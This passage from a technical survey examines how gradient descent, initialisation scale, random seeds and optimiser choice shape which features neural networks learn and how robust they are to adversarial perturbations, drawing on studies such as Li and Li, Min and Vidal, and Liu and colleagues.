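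Non-robust global minima also exist with these labels. Li and colleagues constructed one by adding the sum of all centres in the same class to each w_j. With 50 clusters per class, it needs 53 times the squared weight length for the same margin. They proved that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, starting from small random weights, finds a network with a radius of order √d when the centres have length √d. Their proof holds for fixed output weights and a dimension of at least order k¹⁰.

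They also compared the two kinds of labels on real images by training ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. One task was to tell even from odd digits in MNIST, and the other was to separate two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes. On both tasks, networks trained with all ten labels were more accurate under l2 attacks than networks trained with only two.

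## Which features the network learns first

The theorems on KKT points describe where gradient flow ends up once a network classifies every training example correctly. By then, its weights have usually grown along some features of the data and hardly at all along others. In a few simplified models, one can follow this growth from the start of training, when the weights are close to zero.

### Growth laws for a strong and a weak feature

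In the patch data of Li and Li, a few patches of each example carry a strong, robust feature u, and all the others carry a weak, non-robust feature v. Li and Li showed that during gradient descent each filter stays close to a mixture of its own class's features:

w ≈ A u + B v

A and B start as small random numbers. The gradient for a filter is a sum over patches, and each patch contains only one of the two features. Robust patches therefore change only A, and non-robust patches change only B:

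dA/dt = c Σ σ′(αA) α, summed over the robust patches

dB/dt = c Σ σ′(βB) β, summed over the non-robust patches

The factor c is the probability the network gives to the wrong classes, divided by the number of classes. It is the same in both equations.

For small inputs, the activation in Li and Li's simulation is cubic, σ(z) = z³/3, with slope z². Each example has one robust patch of strength α = 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength β = 1, so the laws become

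A′ = 8cA²

B′ = 15cB²

The 8 is 2³ and the 15 is the number of weak patches. Dividing each equation by the square of its variable and integrating gives

(1/A₀ − 1/A)/8 = (1/B₀ − 1/B)/15

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting values. Suppose they are equal. When B diverges, 1/B is zero, so 1/A is still 7/15 of its initial value. A has grown only about 2.1-fold. For A to diverge first, it must start more than 15/8 times as large as B.

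In the actual network, B does not diverge, because the slope of the activation stops rising once its input reaches 1. If both coefficients start at 0.01, A is 0.021 when B reaches 1. After that, the loss falls quickly, c falls with it, and both coefficients nearly stop growing. With one filter per class, A would leave the cubic range only after B had reached about 86, when the loss would be below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, so no realistic amount of further training would make up for A's slow start.

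In a wide network, random initialization is also unlikely to give A the lead it needs. With a single filter whose two coefficients both start positive, A has that lead in about 31% of random draws. The simulation has 100 filters per class, so the largest A must have a sufficient lead over the largest B. These two maxima are usually close, and if we ignore the noise in the data, the chance of a sufficient lead is well under 1%.

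However, the outcome is sensitive to the numbers. Raising the strength of the robust patch from 2 to 2.5 changes the 8 to 15.6, which slightly favours the robust feature. An activation of power four also slightly favours it, since 2⁴ = 16. Li and Li therefore need the non-robust feature to be denser as measured by a sum of cubes or higher powers, because a simple count of patches would not be enough for their proof.

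### Li and Li's theorem and measurements

Theorem 4.3 extends this comparison to many classes, many filters and noisy data. It assumes that the patch dimension d is large enough and that gradient descent starts from random weights and runs for a number of steps equal to a polynomial in d, divided by the step size. With high probability, the trained network classifies every training example and almost every new example correctly. It still classifies almost all new examples correctly when the robust features are blanked out. But the attack described earlier, which replaces the non-robust feature in each weak patch with that of a randomly chosen wrong class, makes it misclassify almost every example. The attack does not use the trained weights, so the same altered inputs also cause errors in other networks trained in this way. Li and Li suggest that this could help explain why adversarial examples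 transfer between networks.

In the simulation, the non-robust coefficient stayed larger than the robust one throughout 1,000 training steps. This confirms the growth laws. But no classifier can be robust on that data, so the simulation does not show that training missed a robust solution.

Real images have no labelled features, so Li and Li constructed images to stand in for them. For each original image, they computed a second one that produces nearly the same internal representation in a reference network. They treated the new image as carrying the original's non-robust features if the reference network had standard training, and its robust features if it had adversarial training. They then measured how well networks with standard training classified each kind of image. The table gives accuracies in percent. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. The l-infinity attack budget was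 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Clean images | Under attack | Non-robust features only | Robust features only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.56 | 0.04 | 88.11 | 44.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.74 | 0.00 | 91.79 | 61.26 |
| SVHN | 96.84 | 0.16 | 73.91 | 65.38 |

All three networks classified the non-robust images more accurately than the robust ones, although the gap on SVHN is small. They also did far better than chance on the robust images, so they had learned a good deal about robust features too, unlike the filters in the theorem. The test is also partly circular, because the non-robust images came from a network with standard training, and another such network may classify them well simply because the two are alike.

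In a second experiment on CIFAR-10, Li and Li perturbed each image, within the budget of 8/255, to move its representation in a reference network towards that of an image from a chosen target class. They then tested the perturbed images on a separate network with standard training. When the reference network also had standard training, the separate network classified 71% of cats as dogs and 77% of planes as cars. When the reference network was adversarially trained, the rates were 11% and 3%. Attacks through non-robust features therefore succeeded much more often than attacks through robust ones.

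### Neurons turn before they grow

In the patch model, the features are fixed and training changes only their coefficients. On clustered data, a neuron's weight vector can point in any direction, and if the initial weights are small, it can turn before the neuron affects the output.

Take the two-layer ReLU network f(x) = Σ v_j max(w_j·x, 0) with tiny weights. All scores are close to zero, so every example has the same weight in the gradient. Let g be the sum of y_i x_i over the examples that activate a neuron, up to a constant factor. Suppose also that the neuron's output weight v is positive and equal to the length of its weight vector w, a balance that gradient flow preserves. If u is the direction of w, then

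d(log ‖w‖)/dt = u·g

du/dt = g − (u·g)u

The length of w appears on neither right-hand side. The direction therefore turns at a speed that depends only on the data, even when the neuron is tiny, while the length grows exponentially from its initial value. A neuron that starts at length 10⁻⁷ must double in length about 23 times to reach length 1, so it has plenty of time to turn while the network's output is still practically zero.

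Min and Vidal trace this account to Maennel and colleagues (2018), who found that small neurons turn towards a limited set of directions fixed by the data. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) call this phase early alignment. It takes time proportional to the logarithm of one over the scale of the initial weights, so making those weights a thousand times smaller lengthens it only by a fixed amount. In the second phase, the neurons keep their directions and grow until they fit the data.

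### Class averages or single clusters

Min and Vidal use an activation that raises a neuron's ReLU response to a power p. On their clustered data, p determines which directions attract the neurons. During alignment, each active centre of the neuron's own class pulls the neuron with a strength proportional to cos^(p−1) of the angle between them. With p = 1, an ordinary ReLU, all active centres pull equally, but with p = 3 the centres at the smallest angles to the neuron pull hardest.

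The consequences follow from a small calculation. Let a and b be the neuron's components along two centres of its own class. Up to a common factor and a change of time scale, they obey

a′ = a^(p−1) and b′ = b^(p−1)

The table starts from a = 1.2 and b = 1 and gives the ratio a/b as a grows.

| Power p | Ratio at the start | After a grows 10-fold | After a grows 100-fold | Limit direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
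| 1 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.002 | average of the two centres |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | unchanged mixture |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3 | 21 | the closer centre |

For p = 1, both components grow by equal amounts, so their initial difference becomes negligible relative to their size. For p = 2, they grow in proportion to their size, as in the classifier u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, so their ratio stays constant. For p = 3, they follow the same growth law as the coefficients in Li and Li's patch model, and a small initial lead becomes a large one.

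Centres of the opposite class push the neuron away until they no longer activate it. A ReLU neuron can also start out inactive on some clusters of its own class, and those clusters then exert no pull on it. If the training points are the cluster centres, such a neuron tends to the average of the s clusters that activate it, and its length grows at a rate proportional to √s, so neurons that respond to the whole class grow fastest. Suppose the class has six clusters and neurons start with length 10⁻⁷. When a neuron that responds to all six reaches length 1, one that responds to only five has reached about a quarter of that length. A neuron's contribution to the score is the product of its two weights, so the second neuron's contribution is about 6% as large.

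Min and Vidal conjectured that training also ends this way. With enough data and neurons, little noise, very small random initial weights and a long enough run, a ReLU network should match the classifier built from class averages, up to a constant factor. A network with p of at least 3, but not too large, should match the classifier built from single clusters. p cannot be too large because a very high power reduces nearly every neuron's output, and hence its gradient, to almost zero.

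An experiment tested this with ten clusters, six of them positive, in 1,000 dimensions. The networks had 2,000 neurons and initial weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷. In the trained ReLU network, the large neurons pointed only along the two class averages. With p = 3, they pointed along the ten cluster centres, and the network withstood much larger attacks than the ReLU network did. With twenty clusters the results were similar, except that the ReLU network was even more fragile.

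### Feature averaging in ReLU networks

Li and colleagues proved the conjecture for ReLU in a closely related setting and named the effect feature averaging. Their data resemble those of Frei and colleagues, with k exactly perpendicular centres and a noise level of σ = 1. The two classes have similar numbers of clusters. They fix the output weights at +1/m for half the neurons and −1/m for the other half, and train all other parameters by gradient descent on the logistic loss.

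After enough steps, each positive neuron has the weights

w ≈ λ Σ₊ μ_j / d

where the sum runs over all positive centres and λ is the same for every neuron. The negative neurons have the corresponding sum over negative centres, and all the biases stay close to zero. The network then classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but an attack with a length of order √(d/k) fools it on nearly all of them, although a radius of order √d is possible.

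Here the noise helps the neurons learn the average of the cluster centres. The noise vectors are about as long as the centres, so a neuron with random weights is active on at least some examples from nearly every cluster. Each cluster in the neuron's class can therefore begin to contribute to its gradient. Later, the examples with the smallest margins have the most weight in the gradient, which keeps the clusters' contributions nearly equal.

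This theorem gives the weights after a finite number of steps, from order one over the step size up to roughly exp(√k), whereas the results on KKT points describe the limit of training. The theorem requires very small initial weights and a dimension of at least order k¹⁰, which for ten clusters means ten billion dimensions even with a constant of 1.

The effect appears in far fewer dimensions. In a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, each neuron had nearly the same correlation with all five centres of its class. Li and colleagues also took a ResNet-18 that had already learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer ReLU network, and trained the new layers to separate two groups of five classes. They used each class's average internal representation as its centre. The neurons again aligned with all the centres in their group. Training with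 two labels combined the class features even though they were available to the new layers separately.

### Polynomial activations

Min and Vidal also tried their activation on ordinary MNIST digits, with 500 neurons, standard initial weights and the Adam optimiser. The table shows the average accuracy in percent over five runs.

| Test | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
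| Clean images | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| l-infinity attack, 0.05 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| l-infinity attack, 0.1 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| l2 attack, 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| l2 attack, 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |

The gains are large and clean accuracy barely falls, but alignment with single clusters probably does not explain them, because the initial weights were not small and each digit already had its own label. The biggest improvement in most rows also comes between p = 1 and p = 2, although p = 2 only preserves a neuron's mixture of centres. A power of 2 or more also shrinks the many small responses that an attacker would otherwise add up, whatever the neurons' directions.

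When Min and Vidal trained such networks to tell even from odd digits, where each class contains five hidden groups, the neurons did not learn individual digits either. The internal features still varied in more independent directions than those of a ReLU network, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this variety accounts for the extra robustness. They found a similar benefit on photographs from Caltech-256, which they sorted into ten arbitrary groups and first passed through a pretrained network.

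For the clustered data itself, the 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow on the squared loss reaches a nearly optimal radius when p > 2 follows the two phases described above. Let q be the cosine of the angle between a neuron and the centre closest to it. Apart from small errors due to noise, q rises at least as fast as a constant times

p q^(p−1) (1 − q²)

until the neuron points almost exactly at that centre. The neurons then grow. If S is the sum of the squared lengths of all neurons that point at one centre, it follows S′ ≈ S(1 − S) and settles near 1.

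The proof requires initial weights far smaller than any experiment uses. If the noise moves each example a distance of about ν from its cluster's centre, the initial scale must be of order ν^(8K) for K clusters. For ν = 0.1 and ten clusters, this is about 10⁻⁸⁰, whereas the simulations started at 10⁻⁷. The proof also does not cover random starts in high dimensions, where neurons begin near a boundary between two centres and the way they turn depends on the particular training examples.

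*Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers both logistic loss and random starts, on different data. Each class has K perpendicular features, and every image contains some patches with a feature from its class and others with only noise. The network uses an activation like Li and Li's, with a power of at least 3 for small inputs and a constant slope for large ones. Zhang and colleagues proved that each filter's random start determines the direction it grows in, and that together the filters span about 2K independent directions. A network whose filters were the two class averages would span only two. The early cubic growth is therefore enough to keep features apart, even if the activation later becomes linear. Zhang and colleagues studied robustness to background noise, not to adversarial changes.

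Features that overlap may be harder to separate. Simsek et al. (2025), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, analysed networks that must recover k hidden directions, where every pair has the same inner product β. They found that the average of the directions is a saddle point that training can leave when β is below a threshold of the form c/(c + k), and a minimum when β is above it. The threshold falls as k grows, so with more directions, less overlap is enough to make the average a minimum. They used a correlation loss instead of cross-entropy, but groups within real image classes do overlap, so a similar threshold might limit what a polynomial activation can achieve.

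### Simplicity bias and its limits

Li and colleagues regard feature averaging as a form of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions such as linear classifiers, especially early in training. A network of two class averages is close to linear because its score is a linear function of the input wherever both of its neurons are active.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) trained networks on artificial data in which several features each predict the label. A single threshold on the simplest feature separates the classes, while the more complex features require several thresholds. The networks relied almost entirely on the simplest feature, even when the complex ones would have allowed a larger margin, so small changes to the simplest feature were enough to cause errors.

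Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021) proved a special case in *Gradient Descent on Two-Layer Nets*, for leaky ReLU networks trained on linearly separable data in which every example x has a mirror image −x with the opposite label. From very small initial weights, gradient flow converges to the maximum-margin linear classifier, whatever the width of the network. This is the most robust linear classifier without a bias, although a non-linear one may be more robust. A simple change to the data can instead lead gradient flow to a linear classifier with a smaller margin.

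Simplicity explains only some of the results in this section. In Li and Li's patch model, the robust and non-robust features are equally simple, since each uses one coordinate and needs one filter per class. The non-robust feature grows first because its fifteen weak patches together produce a larger gradient. On clustered data, changing p from 1 to 3 makes gradient flow learn ten directions instead of two, so what counts as simple depends on the architecture. When each class has only one cluster, the class averages are the cluster centres, so a network that learns only these averages loses no robustness.

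Most proofs that neurons gather along a few directions assume special data. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) lists earlier results that assume nearly perpendicular inputs, mirror-symmetric classes, positively correlated examples, or a training set of three points. Its own theorem allows general data, but it concerns regression with very wide networks, weight decay and added noise in the updates. As that noise vanishes, the neurons' weights and biases collapse onto at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a linear boundary can divide the training inputs. This bound does not constrain how far the decision boundary lies from the training examples.

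## How the initial weights affect the minimum reached

Most proofs about which features a network learns earliest assume very small random initial weights. From other initial weights, the same training procedure can reach a much worse minimum. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such weights by training networks on random labels, then trained the networks on the correct labels.

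### Pretraining on random labels

Liu and colleagues made several copies of each training image, set a random subset of the pixels in each copy to zero, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it fitted these labels, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with the correct labels. The pretraining stage used no information about the images' true classes.

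With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 100% training accuracy from both random initial weights and the pretrained weights, but test accuracy was 84.8% from the random weights and 56.0% from the pretrained ones. Both classifiers correspond to global minima, since scaling up the last layer of either network would send its training loss to zero.

Training moved the pretrained weights much less than the random ones. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the starting and final weights as a fraction of the final weights' length. It was 0.95 from the random start and 0.21 from the pretrained one. In their two-dimensional example with two well-separated clusters, the decision boundary ran roughly midway between the clusters after training from a random start. From the pretrained start, it stayed irregular and passed close to several training points.

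They also attacked ResNet-50 networks with the gradient-sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the loss. On all four image datasets, small shifts did more damage to the networks that started from pretrained weights. But the attack takes a single step, and a stronger one might narrow the difference.

Three common additions to SGD largely remove the effect of the bad start. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

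| Training on the correct labels | Random start | Pretrained start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With random crops and flips | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to regularisation, because augmented images and weight decay penalise complicated networks even far from any minimum. This cannot explain why momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, closes almost the whole gap on its own, since momentum leaves the loss function unchanged. With their coefficient of 0.9 and the same learning rate, momentum makes movement in a consistent direction about ten times as fast, so longer steps may allow training to leave the bad region.

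With all three additions, the relative distance from the pretrained start rises to 12.4. Much of this comes from the weights shrinking. The measure divides the distance by the length of the final weight vector, so a value of 12.4 implies that the starting vector was more than 11 times as long as the final one.

No standard initialisation produces weights like these. But the experiment shows that SGD does not always avoid poor minima, since it converged to one when it started nearby.

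### Lazy and rich training

How far training moves the weights also depends on their initial size. Let θ₀ be the initial weights. Near θ₀, a network is close to its linear approximation:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

This function is linear in the weights but usually not in the input. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if gradient descent on the network and on its linear approximation follow nearly the same path until training stops. In lazy training, the tangent kernel, which determines how a gradient step on one input changes the output at another, stays close to its initial value. The network in effect fits a linear classifier on the fixed random features ∇f(x; θ₀). In rich training, the kernel and the features change substantially.

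Large initial weights make training lazy. If all the initial weights of a homogeneous network of degree L are multiplied by c, the gradient of its output with respect to the weights grows by a factor of c^(L−1). The weights then need to move only 1/c^(L−1) as far to change the output by a given amount. Since the weights are also c times as large, their relative movement falls by a factor of c^L. For example, doubling the initial weights of a three-layer network reduces the relative movement to an eighth. This argument assumes that the initial output stays near zero, which Chizat and colleagues ensure by subtracting it or by pairing neurons that cancel each other.

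The effect on robustness can go either way. Take a variant of the earlier classifier with squared weights:

f(x) = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

All four weights start at a, so every initial score is zero. The training points are (1, 0.5), labelled +1, and (−1, −0.5), labelled −1. Gradient flow multiplies u₁ by exp(2s) and v₁ by exp(−2s), where s increases during training. It multiplies u₂ and v₂ by exp(s) and exp(−s), because the second coordinate is half as large. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are therefore

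w₁ = 2a² sinh(4s)

w₂ = 2a² sinh(2s)

and their ratio is w₂/w₁ = 1/(2 cosh(2s)). If a is large, a small s is enough to fit the data, and the ratio stays near 1/2, which is the direction of the maximum-margin linear classifier. If a is small, s must become large and the ratio approaches zero. The table compares three starts at the moment when both margins reach 10 and the loss is 0.0000454.

| Initial weight a | Growth of u₁ | w₂/w₁ | l2 radius | l-infinity radius |
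| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.02-fold | 0.50 | 1.118 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 3-fold | 0.30 | 1.102 | 0.884 |
| 0.1 | 31-fold | 0.03 | 1.015 | 0.985 |

Lazy training gives the larger l2 radius here, and rich training gives the larger l-infinity radius. The ratio tends to zero from every starting point, but for a = 10 the l2 radius drops below 1.05 only when the margins are near 8,000 and the loss is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. In practice, the initial scale therefore determines which classifier training produces.

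On real images, lazy training can fail to get near a global minimum. Chizat and colleagues made wide convolutional networks lazy by multiplying their outputs by ten million and rescaling the loss to match. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the test accuracy of a VGG-11 from 89.7% to 61.7% and that of a ResNet-18 from 91.0% to 56.7%. The lazy networks reached training accuracies of only 61.0% and 55.0%, because their linear approximations are very slow to train. Since they were so far from a global minimum, the comparison does not establish that lazy training selects worse minima.

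*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes lazy training as a by-product of how the network is scaled, and width alone does not cause it. Chizat and colleagues proved that training a two-layer network with m neurons becomes lazy as m grows if the output is a sum over neurons divided by √m. Dividing by m instead keeps training rich. Under standard initialisation, networks approach the lazy regime as all their layers widen, but Chizat and colleagues argue that the networks that perform well are far from this limit.

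### Weights that training never changes

Even in rich training, some parts of the weights can keep their initial values. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies training inputs that all lie in a subspace P of the d-dimensional input space. Let ℓ be the number of dimensions orthogonal to P.

The loss gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is a linear combination of training inputs, so it lies in P, and training never changes the part of the weights orthogonal to P. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it keep their random initial values. The orthogonal part has no effect on the training loss, so it can take any value at a global minimum. If it were zero, input changes orthogonal to P would not affect the network's output, but random initial values make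 the output sensitive to them.

Melamed and colleagues calculated how strong this response is in two-layer ReLU networks with m neurons and fixed output weights of ±1/√m. The incoming weights start as independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation β. For an input in P that activates k neurons, the part of the score's gradient orthogonal to P has, with high probability, a length between

β√(kℓ/(2m)) and β√(2kℓ/m)

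For d = 784, ℓ = 752, the standard choice β = 1/√d, and an input that activates half the neurons, the length is between 0.49 and 0.98. If the gradient stayed constant, a change of length 5 to 10 could reduce a score of 5 to zero. For comparison, an input with coordinates of about 1 has length 28.

Because the gradient of a ReLU network is not constant, Melamed and colleagues also proved that an adversarial change exists. To lower a score, the attacker adds to the input the frozen parts of all neurons with negative output weights and subtracts those of all neurons with positive ones. Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every input in P. If a constant share of neurons is active and a constant share of dimensions is unused, the length of the required change is at most a constant times the score, whereas typical inputs have length √d.

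The proof needs far more unused dimensions than neurons, over 64,000 for a network with 100 neurons. The guarantee is also weak at that size and becomes meaningful only in higher dimensions. If 25 active neurons have output weights of the sign opposite to the score, the bound on the length is about 45 times the score. For a score of 5, the bound is 226, nearly the input's own length of about 254.

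This weakness disappears in the limit of training. At a KKT point, each neuron's incoming weights are a combination of training inputs, so they have no part orthogonal to P. In an actual run, the part orthogonal to P stays fixed while the rest grows. The distance that an attacker must move orthogonally to P grows at least in proportion to the score, but the score grows only about logarithmically with the number of steps.

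Smaller initial weights improve robustness because the gradient's component orthogonal to P is proportional to their scale, β. Reducing β to 1/(d√2), about a fortieth of the standard value for d = 784, limits the length of this component to 1/√d. An attacker who moves orthogonally to P then needs a change roughly as long as the input.

Weight decay shrinks the frozen part during training. With step size η and penalty λ, each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, so T steps multiply it by (1 − ηλ)^T. Liu and colleagues used η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 for their first 150 passes over CIFAR-10, in batches of 128 images. Without momentum, this schedule would reduce any weight that receives no gradient from the data to about 5% of its initial value.

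Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of initial scale on three-layer networks, using MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. When they made the first layer's initial weights smaller, an attacker needed larger changes to fool the network, whether the changes were orthogonal to the subspace or unrestricted. The initial scale made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace. This fits the theory of class averages, in which the vulnerable directions are combinations of the training data and small initial weights do not protect against attacks along them.

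Real images lie only approximately in a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. In most of the remaining directions, the weights receive a weak gradient rather than none.

Adversarial examples that come from frozen weights should also transfer poorly between networks, since each network has its own random values. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reaches this conclusion for regression with a random, untrained first layer. A small shift of all inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple that network's error but barely affects another with different random weights and the same test error. By contrast, the universal perturbations that Vardi and colleagues derived from the KKT conditions depend only on the data. Because adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained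 networks, random initial weights cannot fully explain them.

### Initial scale, width and depth

In lazy training, part of the network's initial random function can remain after training. With squared loss, the linear approximation fits the difference between the labels and the initial output, so the trained network is the initial function plus a correction. The correction cancels the initial function on the training examples but may not cancel it fully on other inputs.

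In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) analysed the effect of initial weights in networks with a quadratic activation that learn a quadratic function from unlimited data. They measured non-robustness by the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the input. Their theorem shows that the function a lazy network computes at initialization doesn't change its average test error after training, but adds that function's own average squared gradient to the trained network's non-robustness. In simulations with 450 input dimensions, large initial weights made the network less robust by this measure.

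The theorem cannot hold in full for networks wide enough to fit the target exactly, because a quadratic function with zero test error is identical to the target and so has the same gradient. The added fragility can arise only where training leaves part of the initial function in place. In the fully trained networks that Dohmatob and Bietti also studied, the limit does not depend on the random initial weights.

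Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, derived bounds on how much a small random input change alters the output of a deep ReLU network in the lazy regime, on average and to first order. This quantity essentially measures the average gradient. For a network with L layers, the bound first rises with width and then falls, peaking at around L³/2 neurons per layer, or 500 for ten layers.

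The effect of depth on the bound depends on the initialisation. Two common rules draw each weight with variance 1/n (LeCun) or 2/n (He), where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The bound grows with depth under He initialisation, but shrinks by a factor of √2 with each additional layer under LeCun initialisation.

Deep networks with LeCun initialisation have smaller gradients but not necessarily larger robust radii, because their scores shrink too. Each ReLU layer passes on only about half of the squared signal, and LeCun initialisation does not compensate for the loss. Dividing all scores by 16 changes no predicted label, so it leaves the robust radii unchanged. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the predicted trends in trained networks on MNIST, and they found much smaller output changes in two-layer networks with tiny initial weights than in lazy ones. However, they did not divide the output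 changes by the scores, so part of the difference may come from smaller scores.

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, tested actual attacks, mainly on graph neural networks, which classify nodes in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They also proved an upper bound on the damage an attack can do. The bound increases with the norm of the initial weights and contains a factor of 2^t for each layer, where t is the number of training epochs. For two layers and 100 epochs, these factors multiply to more than 10⁶⁰, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a trained network, although they note that small step sizes make it tighter.

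Their experiments are stronger evidence. On two citation datasets, attacks that changed links succeeded more often when the initial weights had a larger variance. For some attacks that changed 30% or 40% of the links, the gap was between 5 and 15 percentage points. They also compared four initialisation schemes for an ordinary network on MNIST. Clean accuracy was similar for all four, but accuracy at an attack budget of 0.1 differed by around 60 points between the best and worst schemes. The schemes differ in more than scale, so this larger gap doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

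### Differences between random seeds

Even with the same initialisation scheme, each run starts from different random numbers. The seed of the random number generator usually determines both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Most studies of the seed's effect measure accuracy on changed data rather than under adversarial attack.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

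The models differed greatly on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. In one group of examples, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that only checks whether both sentences contain the same words answers yes, which is wrong. Accuracy on this group ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, whereas guessing would give 50%.

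McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later support from Juneja and colleagues, who found that models that relied on shared words and models that used sentence structure lie in separate basins of the loss. The runs lasted only three passes over the data, so the models may not have been close to a global minimum.

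*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports similar differences for images. It covers 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, and 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger pretrained network. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

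| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread between ResNet-50 runs is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on standard images, but only two or three times as large for brightness changes and ObjectNet. The seed therefore matters much more for some changes than for others. Standard accuracy also poorly predicted which runs would do well on the corrupted images.

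### Initial weights or data order

Neither of these studies separates the effect of the initial weights from that of the order of the training examples. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied them independently, with five sets of initial weights and three data orders. The two had about the same influence on accuracy under changed data, and neither affected accuracy on ordinary test data. The paper cites Dodge and colleagues (2020), who found that the two had comparable effects when fine-tuning BERT.

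The initial weights and the data order have overlapping effects on the final loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter language model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 across runs that differed only in their initial weights, and 0.0072 across runs that differed only in data order. If the two effects were independent, changing both would give a standard deviation of 0.0105, but the measured value was 0.0082. These estimates are rough because each condition had only five runs.

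*The FID Lottery* (2026) found the same pattern in image generators, using a standard score for how closely generated images resemble real ones. Changing only the initial weights reproduced 67% of the score's full standard deviation between seeds, changing only the data order reproduced 51%, and changing only the random noise that this kind of training adds at every step reproduced 77%.

A likely reason for the overlap is that training amplifies small differences, so once two runs diverge, further sources of randomness add little variety. A particular draw of initial weights therefore need not be good or bad in itself. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) tested this by combining the initial weights from each of ten pretraining seeds with the data orders from the others. How well a seed's original model generalised after fine-tuning was almost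 uncorrelated with how well models generalised when they used its initial weights with other data orders (−0.12) or its data order with other initial weights (0.02). In a separate comparison with fine-tuning seeds, the pretraining seed as a whole still accounted for 89.9% of the variance. Each combination had only one pretraining run, so some of the apparent interaction between weights and order could be other random variation between runs.

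## The effect of the optimiser, the step size and the length of training

The theorem that training approaches a KKT point of the margin problem applies to gradient flow in the limit of infinite time. In practice, people use other optimisers, take finite steps and stop after a fixed budget, and any of these choices can change which minimum the network ends up near.

### Steepest descent in different norms

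Gradient descent is one of the steepest descent methods. Each method uses the update that lowers the loss most, to first order, among all updates of a given size. The methods differ in the norm that measures this size. Suppose the negative gradient is (3, 1). In the l2 norm, the best update points along (3, 1), which is gradient descent. In the l1 norm, it points along (1, 0), so only the weight with the largest gradient changes, which is coordinate descent. In the l-infinity norm, it points along (1, 1), so every weight changes by the same amount, which is sign descent.

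*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended Lyu and Li's theorem to the whole family, again for homogeneous networks and infinitely small steps. Each method's parameter margin and margin problem use the norm that defines the method in place of the l2 norm. Any direction that the weights keep returning to is a KKT direction of the method's margin problem.

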